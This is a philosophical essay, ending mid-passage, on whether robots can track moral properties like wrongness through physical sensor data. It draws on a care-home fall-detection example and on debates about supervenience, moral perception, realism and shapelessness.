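# Can Robots Track Moral Properties by Detecting Physical Ones?

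## From sensor readings to moral verdicts: what is being asked

Machine ethics studies whether artificial systems could make moral decisions without a human in charge, and how engineers might build them. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn 2022) describes such systems as ones that recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account in what they do. Recognising those aspects is itself a problem for a robot. Its cameras, microphones and force sensors detect physical properties such as force, loudness, posture and shape, and a program can compute others from their readings. No sensor detects moral properties such as cruelty, neglect or wrongness, so a robot can respond to them only by way of physical properties that accompany them. How well it can do this is partly a philosophical question and partly an engineering one.

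An invented example shows why the route from sensor readings to moral verdicts is uncertain. In the common room of a care home, a robot's camera shows a carer holding an older resident by the arm. The hold is help if the resident is about to fall, but if she is steady on her feet and does not want it, it is an assault, in the moral sense of a wrongful use of force. Keeping clear of her can also be wrong, because standing by while she falls is neglect. In this simplified example, one fact, whether the resident is about to fall, settles the verdict. In a real home, her wishes, her medical history and her relationship with the carer would also matter.

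### From pixels to an alarm

Similar prototypes exist. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a commercial robot dog that keeps an older person company at home and checks on them when something looks wrong. Its fall detector goes through the same stages the care-home robot would need.

The sensor reading comes from a webcam, and at this stage the system holds nothing but values for the pixels in each frame. A program then estimates where the shoulders and hips are and calculates a body centre from them. That position, and its movement over time, is a computed feature. Classification follows by a fixed rule. If the body centre drops by more than 0.30 of the picture's height within 1.2 seconds, a counter goes up by one; each negative check takes one off; at a count of three the system reports "fall evidence". To choose an action, the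 system combines this with evidence of prolonged lying (L), prolonged eye closure (E) and distressed speech (V) in a risk score:

R = min{1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V}

Each letter is 1 while that kind of evidence is active and 0 otherwise. A fall alone gives 0.55, above the high-risk threshold of 0.50. The robot stops, raises its body slightly and asks, "Are you okay?" If nobody confirms safety within 60 seconds, it sounds an alarm. A fall followed by lying down gives 0.90 and cuts the wait to 20 seconds.

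Nothing in this chain represents a moral wrong. If the system were monitoring the carer and the resident, it might report a fall or fail to report one, but it would have no output for "assault". A moral verdict would have to be added, and there is more than one place to add it.

Moral judgement can enter at the step from classification to action. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, writes the rules of a pre-programmed moral machine in the form F1, …, Fn → A, where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. In the care home, a rule might be: someone is holding the resident, she is steady, she is unwilling → call the staff. The rule does not contain the word "wrong", but whoever wrote it made a moral judgement about which action those features call for. Graff adds that camera pixels usually have no direct moral relevance, so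 the machine must first extract the features on the left of the arrow. If people supply those features instead, they have done a crucial part of the moral work.

A system that learns from examples instead gets its verdicts from the people who label those examples. They watch recorded clips and mark each one "wrong" or "not wrong", and training adjusts the system until its outputs match their marks. The examples therefore already contain moral verdicts before the robot observes the common room.

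Choosing a program's settings can also involve an unstated moral judgement. Meng and colleagues chose their weights and waiting times by hand. A long wait leaves an injured person on the floor, where the risk of complications and death rises with time, but a short wait raises the alarm over someone who has dozed off in a chair and does not hear the question. Sixty seconds is only a number in the program, but choosing it means deciding how to trade one of these problems against the other.

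An older proposal introduces morality even earlier, in the control of attention. Computer models of visual attention score parts of an image for features such as strong colour or odd orientation, then add the scores together in a "saliency map", which directs the system's attention to whatever stands out. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) suggests doing the same for morality, so that an elderly lady coming aboard would add moral salience to the scene. Such a map could turn the robot's camera towards the resident's arm, but it would not settle what the robot should conclude about the hand on that arm.

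### Three things a robot might detect

Designers could try to make the care-home robot detect a physical property, a morally relevant state, or a moral property, and succeeding at one does not guarantee succeeding at the others.

Physical properties in the scene include the pressure of the carer's hand and the speed at which the resident's hips move downwards. Faraci (2014) writes in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* that nearly everyone agrees that people perceive "low-level" properties such as shape, colour and motion. Even these can be hard for a robot to detect. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) reports that black trousers and skirts interfered with a robot's detection of knees and ankles, which it needs to recognise when someone sits, stands or loses balance. A robot could therefore fail to detect the movements of a resident in a dark skirt,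 before it has any moral question to assess.

A morally relevant state is a non-moral fact that bears on a moral verdict. Pain, danger, consent and the resident's loss of balance are all examples. A physiotherapist could establish that the resident is losing her balance without holding any moral opinion about the carer. Much of the engineering for care settings aims to detect states of this kind. *A Real-Time Human Action Recognition Model for Assisted Living* (Wang, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a model for detecting falls, staggering and chest pain, none of which is itself a wrongdoing.

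The state and the physical property that signals it can occur separately. In one set of trials by Meng and colleagues, a researcher dropped quickly but under full control into a sitting position and stayed there with eyes open. The system correctly detected the downward movement and reported fall evidence, although nobody had fallen. Meng and colleagues allow for this by not treating "evidence" as confirmation of an emergency and by having the robot ask before it raises the alarm.

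Moral properties are features such as being wrong, cruel, unjust or kind. When a carer grips a resident who is steady on their feet and does not want to be held, the wrongness of the act is a moral property. A robot that could detect balance and consent perfectly would still need some way to get from "this resident is steady, unwilling and held" to "this resident is being wronged".

Moral terms differ in how much they describe. Philosophers call "right", "bad" and "ought" thin terms. Thick terms both evaluate and describe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "kind", "courageous" and "cruel" among them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Jane courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Calling her good conveys little more than praise. *Thick concepts and their role in moral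 psychology* follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in pointing out that the difference is one of degree, with "praiseworthy" thicker than "good" but thinner than "courageous".

Thick terms look like easier targets for a robot than thin ones. "Cruel" suggests at least that somebody suffers, which narrows the search, whereas "wrong" applies to a grip on an arm, a lie and a theft, which do not look or sound alike. "Assault" and "neglect" also behave like thick terms, which is partly why the care-home scene seems tractable. It is disputed, however, whether the descriptive side of such words gives a detector a pattern to work with. A cruelty detector also would not detect wrongness by itself. Faraci argues that perceiving thick properties could supply all our moral knowledge only if knowledge of thin properties rested on knowledge of thick ones, and he doubts that it does.

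### Correlation and tracking

Suppose the care-home robot learned from 200 recordings made in a single home, each showing someone holding a resident's arm. The person holding the arm is wearing a staff tunic in every recording the raters marked as help, and is another resident or a visitor in ordinary clothes in every recording they marked as assault. The robot's program learns to check for the tunic and sorts all 200 correctly.

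A correlation is a statistical association between two properties in a given set of cases. Here, the correlation between wearing a tunic and helping is perfect, so the robot uses the tunic as a proxy, a detectable property that stands in for one it cannot detect directly. When a carer in a tunic later grips a resident to hurry her to lunch, even though she is steady on her feet, the robot classifies the grip as help because of the tunic.

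This robot does not track the difference between help and assault. A system tracks a property if it responds to that property and would respond differently if the property changed, in new cases as well as familiar ones. We can test this by keeping the tunic, the hand and the room the same and changing only whether the resident is falling. The output should change with her balance, but this robot's output stays the same. If a cardigan replaces the tunic while she really is falling, the output changes when it should not.

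Graff makes the same demand of any machine that is supposed to be reliably moral. A good record so far is not enough, because the machine's non-moral programming may have happened to agree with morality in the cases it has faced. The machine would also have to act rightly in situations it has not faced. It need not be infallible. Writing about human perceivers in *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) allows that the link between the features someone sees and the wrongness of an act may hold with a probability below 1. He does rule out a "merely accidental connection", which is what the tunic example involves.

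Yoon (2026), in *Ask Before It Tells*, reports a case in which high test scores did not carry over to a robot's own camera, though the task was to detect bodily cues, not moral properties. Yoon tested two classifiers that sort video by overall appearance into six classes, including staggering, clutching the chest, possible collapse and normal behaviour. On a standard collection of action videos, they were right 97.7% and 94.8% of the time. On 28 clips that one actor performed in front of a bedside robot's camera, they recognised 25% and 29%, averaged over the six classes. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored about 17%. A third system, which worked mainly from the positions of joints, reached 71%. The robot test was small, and Yoon notes that the benchmark scores are inflated because the same videos were used to select the versions tested. Still, the classifier with the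 higher benchmark score did slightly worse in front of the robot, so the benchmark was a poor guide even to which of the two to install.

When Yoon's robot detects a suspicious cue, it asks the person a question, as does the robot that Meng and colleagues built. That would be sensible in the care home, since the resident can say whether she wants the carer's hand on her arm, which her posture can't show. But with the carer standing beside her, she may not be able to answer freely.

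### Seeing a wrong and seeing its wrongness

Suppose a dog in the common room sees the carer's hand close on the resident's arm. If the hold is an assault, the dog has seen an assault. Audi uses this kind of case to distinguish perceiving a wrong deed, which a dog can do, from perceiving its wrongness. Similarly, someone can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty. The term "moral perception" covers only the more demanding achievement of becoming aware of a moral property by perceiving.

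The robot's camera is at least as well placed as the dog to pick up an assault. "The robot detected an assault" can therefore mean that the robot registered an event that was in fact an assault, or that it registered the event as an assault. If a fall detector goes off while the carer manhandles the resident, the sentence is true only in the first, weaker sense, because the detector registered the event as a fall.

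Seeing that an act is wrong takes more than seeing the act, partly because it requires background knowledge. Audi gives the example of a man who slashes the tyres of another man's car. An onlooker can see the slashing without knowing whose car it is. They can see that it is wrong only if they know that the car belongs to someone else and grasp, at least roughly, why destroying another person's property matters. People also make mistakes about what they see. A bystander may take friends who have planned a vigorous exchange for a bully and his victim.

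Someone who merely pays attention to the right things, and notices that the resident is swaying or pulling her arm away, is between the dog and the moral perceiver. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* argues that such attention cannot put a person in a position to gain moral knowledge unless another capacity makes them aware of the moral properties themselves. A robot with excellent detectors for balance and pain would be in a similar position.

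### Existence, learning and perception

The question of whether robots can track moral properties by detecting physical ones contains several others. One is whether any stable mapping from physical to moral properties exists. Many philosophers accept supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. If a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money, a second act that matched the first in every non-moral respect, including the sum taken, the trust betrayed and the consequences, would also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, which gives this example, also stresses that the thesis states a pattern of covariation and does not explain it. The non-moral differences need not be ones that a sensor can register, which is a problem for those who see in this pattern the beginning of an argument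 for moral machines. A carer's helpful hold on a resident and an abusive one could produce identical seconds of video. Supervenience implies only that the two holds differ somewhere, perhaps in the resident's sense of balance or in what she told the carer that morning.

A mapping from physical to moral properties might exist even if a robot could not learn it. Graff describes a healthcare robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert the family depends partly on how capable the patient is of deciding for himself and how overbearing his relatives are. Much of this depends on their shared past, which a programmer can hardly include in a training example. Whether a robot can learn the mapping is therefore a separate question from whether the mapping exists, and the answer depends on the robot's sensors and training examples as much as on the nature of morality.

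Suppose, finally, that a robot did learn the mapping and followed it as well in new cases as in old ones. Would it perceive wrongness, or only behave as if it did? Graff calls a machine a "functionally moral system" if it reliably does the right thing over some range of situations without being a full moral agent. A care home might want nothing more from its robot. Perceiving wrongness may also be harder than it first appears, for people as well as machines. *Which moral properties are eligible for perceptual awareness?* (2020) defends the view that moral perception extends to evaluative properties, such as goodness, and to "pro tanto" ones, which count for or against an act without settling the matter. On that view, a visitor to the common room could see that an unwanted grip counts against what the carer is doing. But the visitor would have to judge, rather than perceive, that the grip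 is wrong all things considered, including the risk of a fall. A robot that could not perceive this would be no worse off in that respect than the visitor.

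## Arguments that a robot could track moral properties

The most direct case for moral detectors starts from supervenience. If that thesis is true, the non-moral facts about a situation, taken together, fix the moral verdict on it. A robot that could detect enough of those facts would have all the information the verdict requires. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
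2. The non-moral differences that matter morally are physical.
3. A robot's sensors, together with programs that compute features from their readings, can detect those physical differences.
4. Therefore some function takes the facts a robot can detect as its input and gives the correct moral verdict as its output.

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. If no function led from the robot's readings to moral verdicts, two situations could produce the same readings but require different verdicts. Premise 1 implies that the situations would differ in some non-moral way, premise 2 that the difference that mattered would be physical, and premise 3 that the robot could detect it. The readings would then differ, which contradicts the assumption that they were the same. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

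### Testing the premises

Premise 1 has wide support, but philosophers find it hard to say which facts the moral facts vary with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the usual candidates. If they are the "natural" facts, two situations with the same natural facts might still differ morally because of what supernatural beings did in them, if such beings are possible. If they are the "non-ethical" facts, the premise conflicts with the view that goodness simply is pleasantness, because on that view two situations that differed only in how pleasant they were would differ ethically but not in any non-ethical fact. Saying that moral facts vary with all the facts avoids both problems but makes the premise trivial, because a moral difference is itself a difference.

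A robot's designers need not worry much about these puzzles, but they have more reason to care how far the covariation extends. Under weak supervenience, things that are alike in the underlying facts are alike morally within any one possible world (a complete way things could have been). Right acts might always maximise happiness in one world and always satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in another. Strong supervenience rules this out by holding the link constant across all possible worlds. A robot works only in the actual world, so even weak supervenience would give it a function to compute. Tracking requires slightly more, because it concerns what the robot would do if things were different, so the link must also hold in those nearby possibilities.

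Global supervenience only requires that two worlds that match in every underlying fact also match in every moral fact. If no stronger form of supervenience holds, whether a carer's grip is morally acceptable could depend on facts anywhere in the world, and the function might need a description of the whole world as its input.

Premise 2 has to account for mental states. Zangwill argues in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* that whatever makes an act right or wrong always includes intentional mental states, meaning those directed at something, such as a belief or a wish. For example, Caligula's act was bad because he took pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. On this account, even a virus that shortens lives without anyone noticing is bad partly because of its effect on people's mental lives. A robot that detected force and posture perfectly but nothing about minds would therefore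 miss part of what makes any act wrong. Someone who thinks that mental states depend entirely on the brain can still defend premise 2, because a difference in what the carer intends would involve a physical difference in the carer's brain. But premise 3 then becomes harder to defend, because a camera across the common room does not pick up brain states.

Premise 3 is false of existing robots. Whether a carer may hold a resident back from the front door can depend on a court order, a promise to her daughter, or what happened the last time she went out alone, and these need not leave any trace in the scene. Zangwill adds that the facts that make an act wrong do not guarantee that it is wrong, because other facts could defeat them. There are indefinitely many possible defeaters, and all of them must be absent for the act to be wrong. No sensor can establish that nothing anywhere justifies holding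 the resident back, even if it can establish that she is steady on her feet.

The premise becomes more plausible if the robot has other sources of information. It could read care plans, keep its own recordings and ask the resident questions, as Yoon's bedside robot does. It does not have to detect every fact that matters, as long as some detectable difference accompanies every moral difference. Where none does, the robot will make errors that more training on the same readings cannot remove. Suppose that, of the holds that produce a given set of readings, nine in ten are help and one in ten is abuse. The robot will be most accurate if it always answers "help", but it will then mistake every case of abuse for help.

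### A function nobody could write down

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would guarantee little that an engineer could use, because the function might be just an enormous table that lists a verdict for each possible situation. If 20 yes-or-no facts settled the verdict, the table would have 1,048,576 rows. With 40 facts, it would have more than a trillion. If the list of possible defeaters is endless, as Zangwill thinks, no finite table would be complete.

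A system that learns from examples is trained on only a few of the table's rows. It can fill in the others only if the table has some regularity, for instance if similar situations mostly have similar verdicts, or if a short rule generates all the rows. Supervenience doesn't guarantee any such regularity. It would hold even if the verdicts were assigned by coin toss, as long as no situation appeared twice with different verdicts. Defenders of shapelessness deny that the real table has a pattern anyone could state in non-moral terms.

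The function might also use the wrong facts. Zangwill distinguishes what a moral property depends on from what it merely supervenes on. Many philosophers think that God would necessarily approve of anything good, but that his approval is not what makes it good. A device that detected divine approval would then always give the right verdict without detecting anything that made an act good. It would track goodness, but it could not explain its verdicts to the resident's family.

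### Whether wrongness can cause a reading

A thermometer works because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. According to the causal objection, a detector can register a property only if that property affects it, as heat affects the thermometer, and moral properties do not cause anything, so no detector can register wrongness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* lists this among the main objections to the view that people perceive moral properties, and it applies just as well to machines.

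The classic source for this worry is an example that the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1977. Someone sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks, "That's wrong!" A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks that a proton has passed. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Harman held that both observers rely on background theories, one about animals, pain and morality and the other about atoms and the apparatus. In the notes' account, the best explanation of the physicist's observation includes a real proton. But the onlooker's belief that cruelty to animals is wrong is enough to explain the onlooker's thought, and whether it actually is wrong adds nothing to the explanation.

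A robot seems to strengthen Harman's case. If its program outputs "wrong" at the sight of the burning cat, we can fully explain the output by citing light, pixels and a classifier trained on verdicts people supplied, without mentioning wrongness.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain observations. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe his test, on which an assumption is irrelevant to explaining something if that thing would have been explained just as well had the assumption been false. Sturgeon grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and applies the test to them. He argues that Hitler would never have ordered the Holocaust if he had not been morally depraved, and that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been and remained less bad. Likewise, nobody would have judged that the children were treating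 the cat wrongly if they had not been.

Supervenience implies that the act could fail to be wrong only if something else about the scene were different. This rules out a reply that Harman's defenders may want to make, namely that the onlooker would think exactly the same thing if the wrongness were removed and the flames and the cat stayed in place. Sturgeon also thought Harman's contrast was unfair, because Harman assumes that the physicist's theory is roughly true but doesn't assume the same of the onlooker's moral views. If the theory of particles were false, protons would not explain the vapour trail either.

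Sturgeon's reply is a better defense of moral explanation than of moral detection. A smoke alarm above the children as they burn the cat would go off, and if they had not been treating the cat wrongly, there would have been no fire and the alarm would have stayed silent. The alarm passes the counterfactual test in this case, but it would also go off for burnt toast and stay silent if the children drowned the cat. Tracking requires the right response across many different cases, which a single true counterfactual does not establish.

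However, tracking may not require wrongness to cause anything. A supermarket scale that prints price labels responds only to weight, but it gives the right price for a bag of apples because the weight determines the price, given the price per kilo. In the same way, the resident's steadiness and unwillingness could make a carer's grip wrong, and could also produce the robot's readings through the resident's stance and her pulling away. Wrongness and the readings would then depend on the same facts, so the robot could track wrongness through its readings.

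This seems a good answer to the causal objection, but the scale depends on someone entering the correct price per kilo, and it prints the wrong label if nobody has entered a discount that applies. A moral gauge would likewise need people to supply the link between the base and the verdict, and it would fail when it did not measure a defeater.

### Werner's test

A gauge can be reliable without perceiving anything. Preston Werner illustrates this in *Which moral properties are eligible for perceptual awareness?* with a light that flashes whenever a cat is lying on a mat 100 miles away. Someone watching the light might tell whether the cat is there more reliably than a person with poor eyesight who is looking at the mat and sometimes mistakes a small dog for the cat. But only the person looking at the mat sees the cat.

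Werner's Counterfactual Strengthening Test separates the two. It uses the idea of a perceptual field, meaning the objects and properties that affect a sense organ in the normal causal way and contribute to how things appear. A person is perceptually aware of a property only if there is no set of facts that meets all of these conditions:

- The facts lie outside the person's perceptual field.
- Had they not obtained, the property could have been absent.
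- Had they been different, the person's experience would have been exactly the same.

Someone looking at a street scene can be aware of the green in it, because the view would change if the green were gone. They cannot be perceptually aware that the street is in Chicago, because the view could stay the same if Chicago did not exist. This test applies only to the nearest alternative situation, so people can see real cats even though a perfect model of a cat is possible.

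All-things-considered wrongness fails the test because facts outside a scene can remove it without changing how the scene looks. Werner supposes that the children burning the cat have been reliably told that thousands of people will die unless they do so. The act may then no longer be wrong, though it looks the same to a passer-by. The badness of the cat's pain passes, provided that people can be perceptually aware of pain, because nothing outside the scene could remove the pain and leave the scene looking the same. Other kinds of badness fail. If income inequality is bad, the facts that make it so are spread across a neighbourhood or a whole country, and no one can take them in at a glance.

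Reasons for action give mixed results. In another of Werner's cases, someone reads a magazine by a pool while a child drowns, and an observer is too far away to help. The reader has a reason to save the child only if she is able to. If she is there because she was put in charge of the child, she would probably not have been there had she been unable to swim. The scene would then have looked different, so her reason passes the test. If she merely happens to be there, being unable to swim might not change how the scene looks, so her reason fails. Whether people can perceive their own reasons depends on whether they perceive the actions open to them, which is disputed in psychology.

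These results depend on the moral theory one accepts. A moral absolutist who thinks that killing an innocent person is always wrong would say that no hidden fact could make such a killing permissible, so its wrongness might pass the test. Werner also offers the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for awareness.

The test concerns human experience, but it adapts easily to a robot if sensor readings replace appearances. It then shows where premise 3 is weakest. Facts beyond the sensors can reverse a verdict of "wrong" even when every reading stays the same. By contrast, if the robot can detect pain, it can more safely conclude from the scene that "this is bad for her." A robot can still use information from outside the scene, much as the person in Werner's example uses the light. It could learn from a note in the care plan about a justification that its camera cannot detect. This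 would not count as perceiving wrongness, but a care home could reasonably be satisfied with it.

### Microscope or weather model

Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that what such a machine could be for depends on what morality is. In their simplified division, realists hold that moral properties are objective and exist independently of what anyone thinks. Antirealists deny this and, in the version they discuss, treat moral properties as features of human beliefs, emotions or attitudes that people project onto a morally neutral world.

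A realist can hope for what Frank and Klincewicz call a "moral microscope", a machine for testing hypotheses about right and wrong, much as an ordinary microscope lets people observe organisms too small to see and test hypotheses about infection. Its designers would still have to decide whether it should advise on particular acts, settle general moral questions, or judge between theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Frank and Klincewicz see two ways it might improve on human judgement. If moral properties have effects, as Sturgeon thought, the machine might detect some that people are not sensitive enough to notice. It might also avoid distortions such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care less about each individual as the number of people in need grows.

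Their main worry, apart from the difficulty of building the device, is how anyone would know that it worked. If it indicated that X should do Y now, people could check the answer only against their other values, principles and judgements about cases, a process that philosophers call wide reflective equilibrium when it is done thoroughly. This check uses the same human judgement that the machine was supposed to improve on. Someone with an ordinary microscope can point it at a hair and compare the image with what they see unaided. Users could test a moral microscope in a similar way on clear cases, but agreement there would not show that it was right in a hard case where its output conflicted with their judgement.

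*Ethical Pragmatism* sharpens this worry with a thought experiment about an oracle called Delphi, which passes every test of historical, mathematical and scientific knowledge. Its instructions lead to cures for diseases and make deep space travel possible, and its first ethical pronouncements fit widely held convictions. Then it makes ethical judgements that startle everyone. Its users must decide whether to revise their morality or conclude that the oracle's expertise does not extend to ethics, and its record in medicine does not settle which they should do.

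If antirealists are right, a moral microscope would have nothing to detect. Frank and Klincewicz suggest an alternative more like a weather-forecasting model, which would take a description of a situation and predict the moral judgement people would form, reflecting their limitations and mistakes. The model could also express attitudes or issue instructions, just as a forecast can warn of bad weather or tell people to stay indoors. Realists can build this model too, because it reproduces human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks moral properties. It is also easier to check than a moral microscope, since its makers can compare its predictions with what people say.

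Simulating moral judgement raises further questions, because philosophers disagree about what a moral judgement is. Cognitivists say it is a belief, while non-cognitivists say it is something closer to a desire or an emotion. Internalists think that a genuine moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, and externalists deny this. If internalists are right, a psychopath who can tell right from wrong but does not care makes no real moral judgements, and neither would an unmotivated machine. Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the easiest machine to build would be based on antirealism, cognitivism and externalism. Its verdicts would take a sentence-like form, but they would not have to match any moral reality or move the machine to act.

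They reasoned this way partly because the programming languages and cognitive architectures they had in mind worked mainly with symbols and sentences. This reason is weaker for image classifiers that learn from examples. They also conceded an anonymous reviewer's point that being easy to build does not make up for being wrong about morality.

### Tracking under different theories of morality

Their division into realists and antirealists is deliberately coarse. Finer distinctions change what it would mean for the care-home robot to track wrongness.

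Naturalists hold that moral properties are natural properties. If wrongness were the property of failing to maximise happiness, a robot that detected that property would detect wrongness itself. The causal objection would be much weaker, since natural properties can have effects. Researchers would still have to establish which natural property wrongness is and find a way to measure it, which could be difficult for a property such as total happiness that a camera cannot observe directly.

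Non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are something over and above natural ones, does not rule out tracking. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, maintain that there are irreducibly normative facts whether or not the things that count as reasons form a pattern in descriptive terms. If there is such a pattern, a robot could follow it and give correct verdicts without detecting the normative facts themselves. It would be like the supermarket scale, and its designers would need another way to know which natural facts make acts wrong.

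If morality is response-dependent, an act is wrong because of how people would respond to it, usually with conditions on who those people are and how much they know. A robot that correctly predicted the relevant responses would therefore correctly detect wrongness. But it would have to model the right responses. Hurried strangers watching a five-second clip of a carer's grip on a resident may judge it differently from informed and impartial people who have heard from the resident.

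Whether the robot could track wrongness if anti-realism is true depends on the form of anti-realism. According to error theory, ordinary claims that acts are wrong are all false, so the robot has no wrongness to track, though it could still track what people call wrong. Expressivists hold that to call an act wrong is to express an attitude towards it. They can say that the robot tracks wrongness, but in saying so they partly endorse the standard it applies. Someone with different attitudes could know everything about how the robot works and still refuse to agree that it tracks wrongness.

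### Too many facts to follow

Even a perfect moral detector might not settle what anyone should do. In *From Plotinus to Rorty*, Dasgupta imagines an isolated community that practises human sacrifice. Its members judge acts by whether they promote the will of their God, who demands the killing of atheists. Dasgupta assumes, for the sake of argument, that "we" judge acts by whether they maximise pleasure, and that this is the true account of rightness for every culture. On these assumptions, killing atheists is wrong.

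The other community can have its own concept, which Dasgupta writes as "right*", that applies to exactly those acts that promote their God's will. It is then also true that killing atheists is right*. Neither side has made a factual error, and both can accept both statements. It does not help to reply that people should do what is right and not what is right*, because the other community has its own "should*", and it is equally true that people should* do what is right*.

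Each community could in principle build a robot, one tracking rightness and the other rightness*, both without error. The argument from supervenience would support the two projects equally, and no one could tell from either robot's readings which robot to obey.

Dasgupta argues that only a further fact could break the tie, by making one standard authoritative in reality itself and not just for one community. An ordinary descriptive fact could not do this. "We" organise our lives around pleasure, but the others organise theirs around their God's will, so someone would have to explain why the first fact carries more authority than the second, and the problem would start again. Objectivity therefore requires what he calls primitive normativity, a normative property that does not reduce to any descriptive one. *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (Dasgupta 2025) also builds primitive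 normativity into the analysis of objectivity. In the essay discussed above, he says he is happy to give objectivity up.

Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, likewise argues that the facts, including the normative facts, do not settle the questions at the centre of people's normative lives. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that "ought" might pick out a more natural property than its rival does, meaning one that marks a deeper division in reality. But people would then have to decide whether to follow the more natural property. Another is that there may be too few normative properties for the rival property to exist, but that would leave open whether to consult normative properties at all.

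This argument depends heavily on what objectivity requires. Dasgupta makes a similar argument about natural properties in science, and Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, replies that a proper understanding of objectivity answers that challenge. If a similar reply works in ethics, rightness* is no more threatening than any other odd property that nobody needs to care about. If it does not, the people who commission a moral detector have to choose which standard it should track, and improving the detector will not settle that choice.

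## Arguments that no stable physical pattern exists

Even if the physical facts together settle every moral verdict, any one of them may be a poor guide to it. The care-home scene can show this with numbers. Suppose only two facts matter: whether the carer is holding the resident, and whether the resident is about to fall. As before, the carer acts wrongly when exactly one of these is true. Suppose also that the carer is holding the resident in half of all scenes, and that the resident is about to fall in a share p of scenes, whether or not she is being held.

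In scenes with a hold, the carer acts wrongly whenever the resident is steady, which is a share 1 − p of those scenes. In scenes without one, the carer acts wrongly whenever she is about to fall, which is a share p. Half of all scenes therefore contain a wrong, whatever p is. Holding and wrongness occur together in (1 − p)/2 of all scenes. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in ½ × ½ = ¼ of them. The difference between these figures, (1 − 2p)/4, is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is ½, gives the correlation:

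(1 − 2p)/4 ÷ ¼ = 1 − 2p

A correlation of 1 would mean that holding and wrongness always go together, and a correlation of −1 that one always excludes the other.

| Share of scenes in which she is about to fall (p) | Holds that are wrong | Failures to hold that are wrong | Correlation between holding and wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% | −0.2 |

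In a lounge where most residents walk well, p might be 0.1, and a robot that reported a wrong if and only if it detected a hold would be right in 90% of scenes. On a ward where people are relearning to walk after hip surgery, p might be 0.6, and the same robot would be right in 40% of scenes, worse than tossing a coin. The moral rule is the same in both places, and the physical facts of each scene determine whether a wrong occurred.

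However, a program that had both facts would never make a mistake. The example shows the risk of relying on one cue, but not whether enough cues together would form a pattern. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that no collection of non-moral cues would.

### The outsider's difficulty

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) is the usual source for this claim. It starts from a kind person, who reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it. In McDowell's view, this person is aware of what the situation requires and acts for that reason, not from blind habit or instinct. A lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct, so people call her courageous only by courtesy. McDowell calls the kind person's awareness a reliable sensitivity and counts what it delivers as knowledge.

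In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell considered whether someone could match another person's moral verdicts without sharing that person's concerns. His non-cognitivist opponents thought this was possible. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that non-cognitivists divide a thick concept such as "cruel" into a descriptive component and an evaluative one, and hold that people can master the first independently of the second. If they are right, a robot could learn the descriptive component of "cruel" and leave the disapproval to people.

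In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the central passage of McDowell's reply. McDowell grants supervenience but says that non-moral terms may offer no way to group together exactly the acts that competent speakers call cruel, however many such acts we list. Someone who knew only the non-moral descriptions of those acts might then have no reliable way to tell whether the next act belonged on the list. They might have to understand what cruelty is before they could see why the acts belong together.

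Margaret Little's examples, which Väyrynen also quotes, show why it is plausible that no stable physical pattern exists. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap causes pain without being cruel. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin describes an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it. The refusal may be cruel, but it may be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing may be kinder. Kirchin suspects such variations could continue indefinitely.

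A robot that can detect only force, loudness and posture is an extreme case of McDowell's outsider. It could store thousands of recordings of cruel acts and still have no basis for grouping withholding a party invitation with kicking a dog.

McDowell concludes only that there *may* be no non-moral grouping, and he presents this as removing a prejudice. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that no such grouping exists. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative terms are shapeless for all we know. He replies that they may also not be shapeless, for all he knows.

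### What would count as a shape

Shapelessness is the thesis that the things a moral term applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. It is easily confused with weaker claims that would pose less of a problem for a robot.

The claim that "wrong" is shapeless, meaning that wrong acts share no physical pattern, is stronger than the claim that the pattern is very complicated. Suppose a physical rule with ten thousand clauses correctly sorted every possible act into wrong and not wrong. "Wrong" would then have a shape, even if no one could remember the rule or perhaps even write it down. Väyrynen stresses that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle and does not follow from the limits of human language or thought. If the pattern is merely complicated, a machine might even have an advantage in detecting it, because it can store far more clauses than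 a person can.

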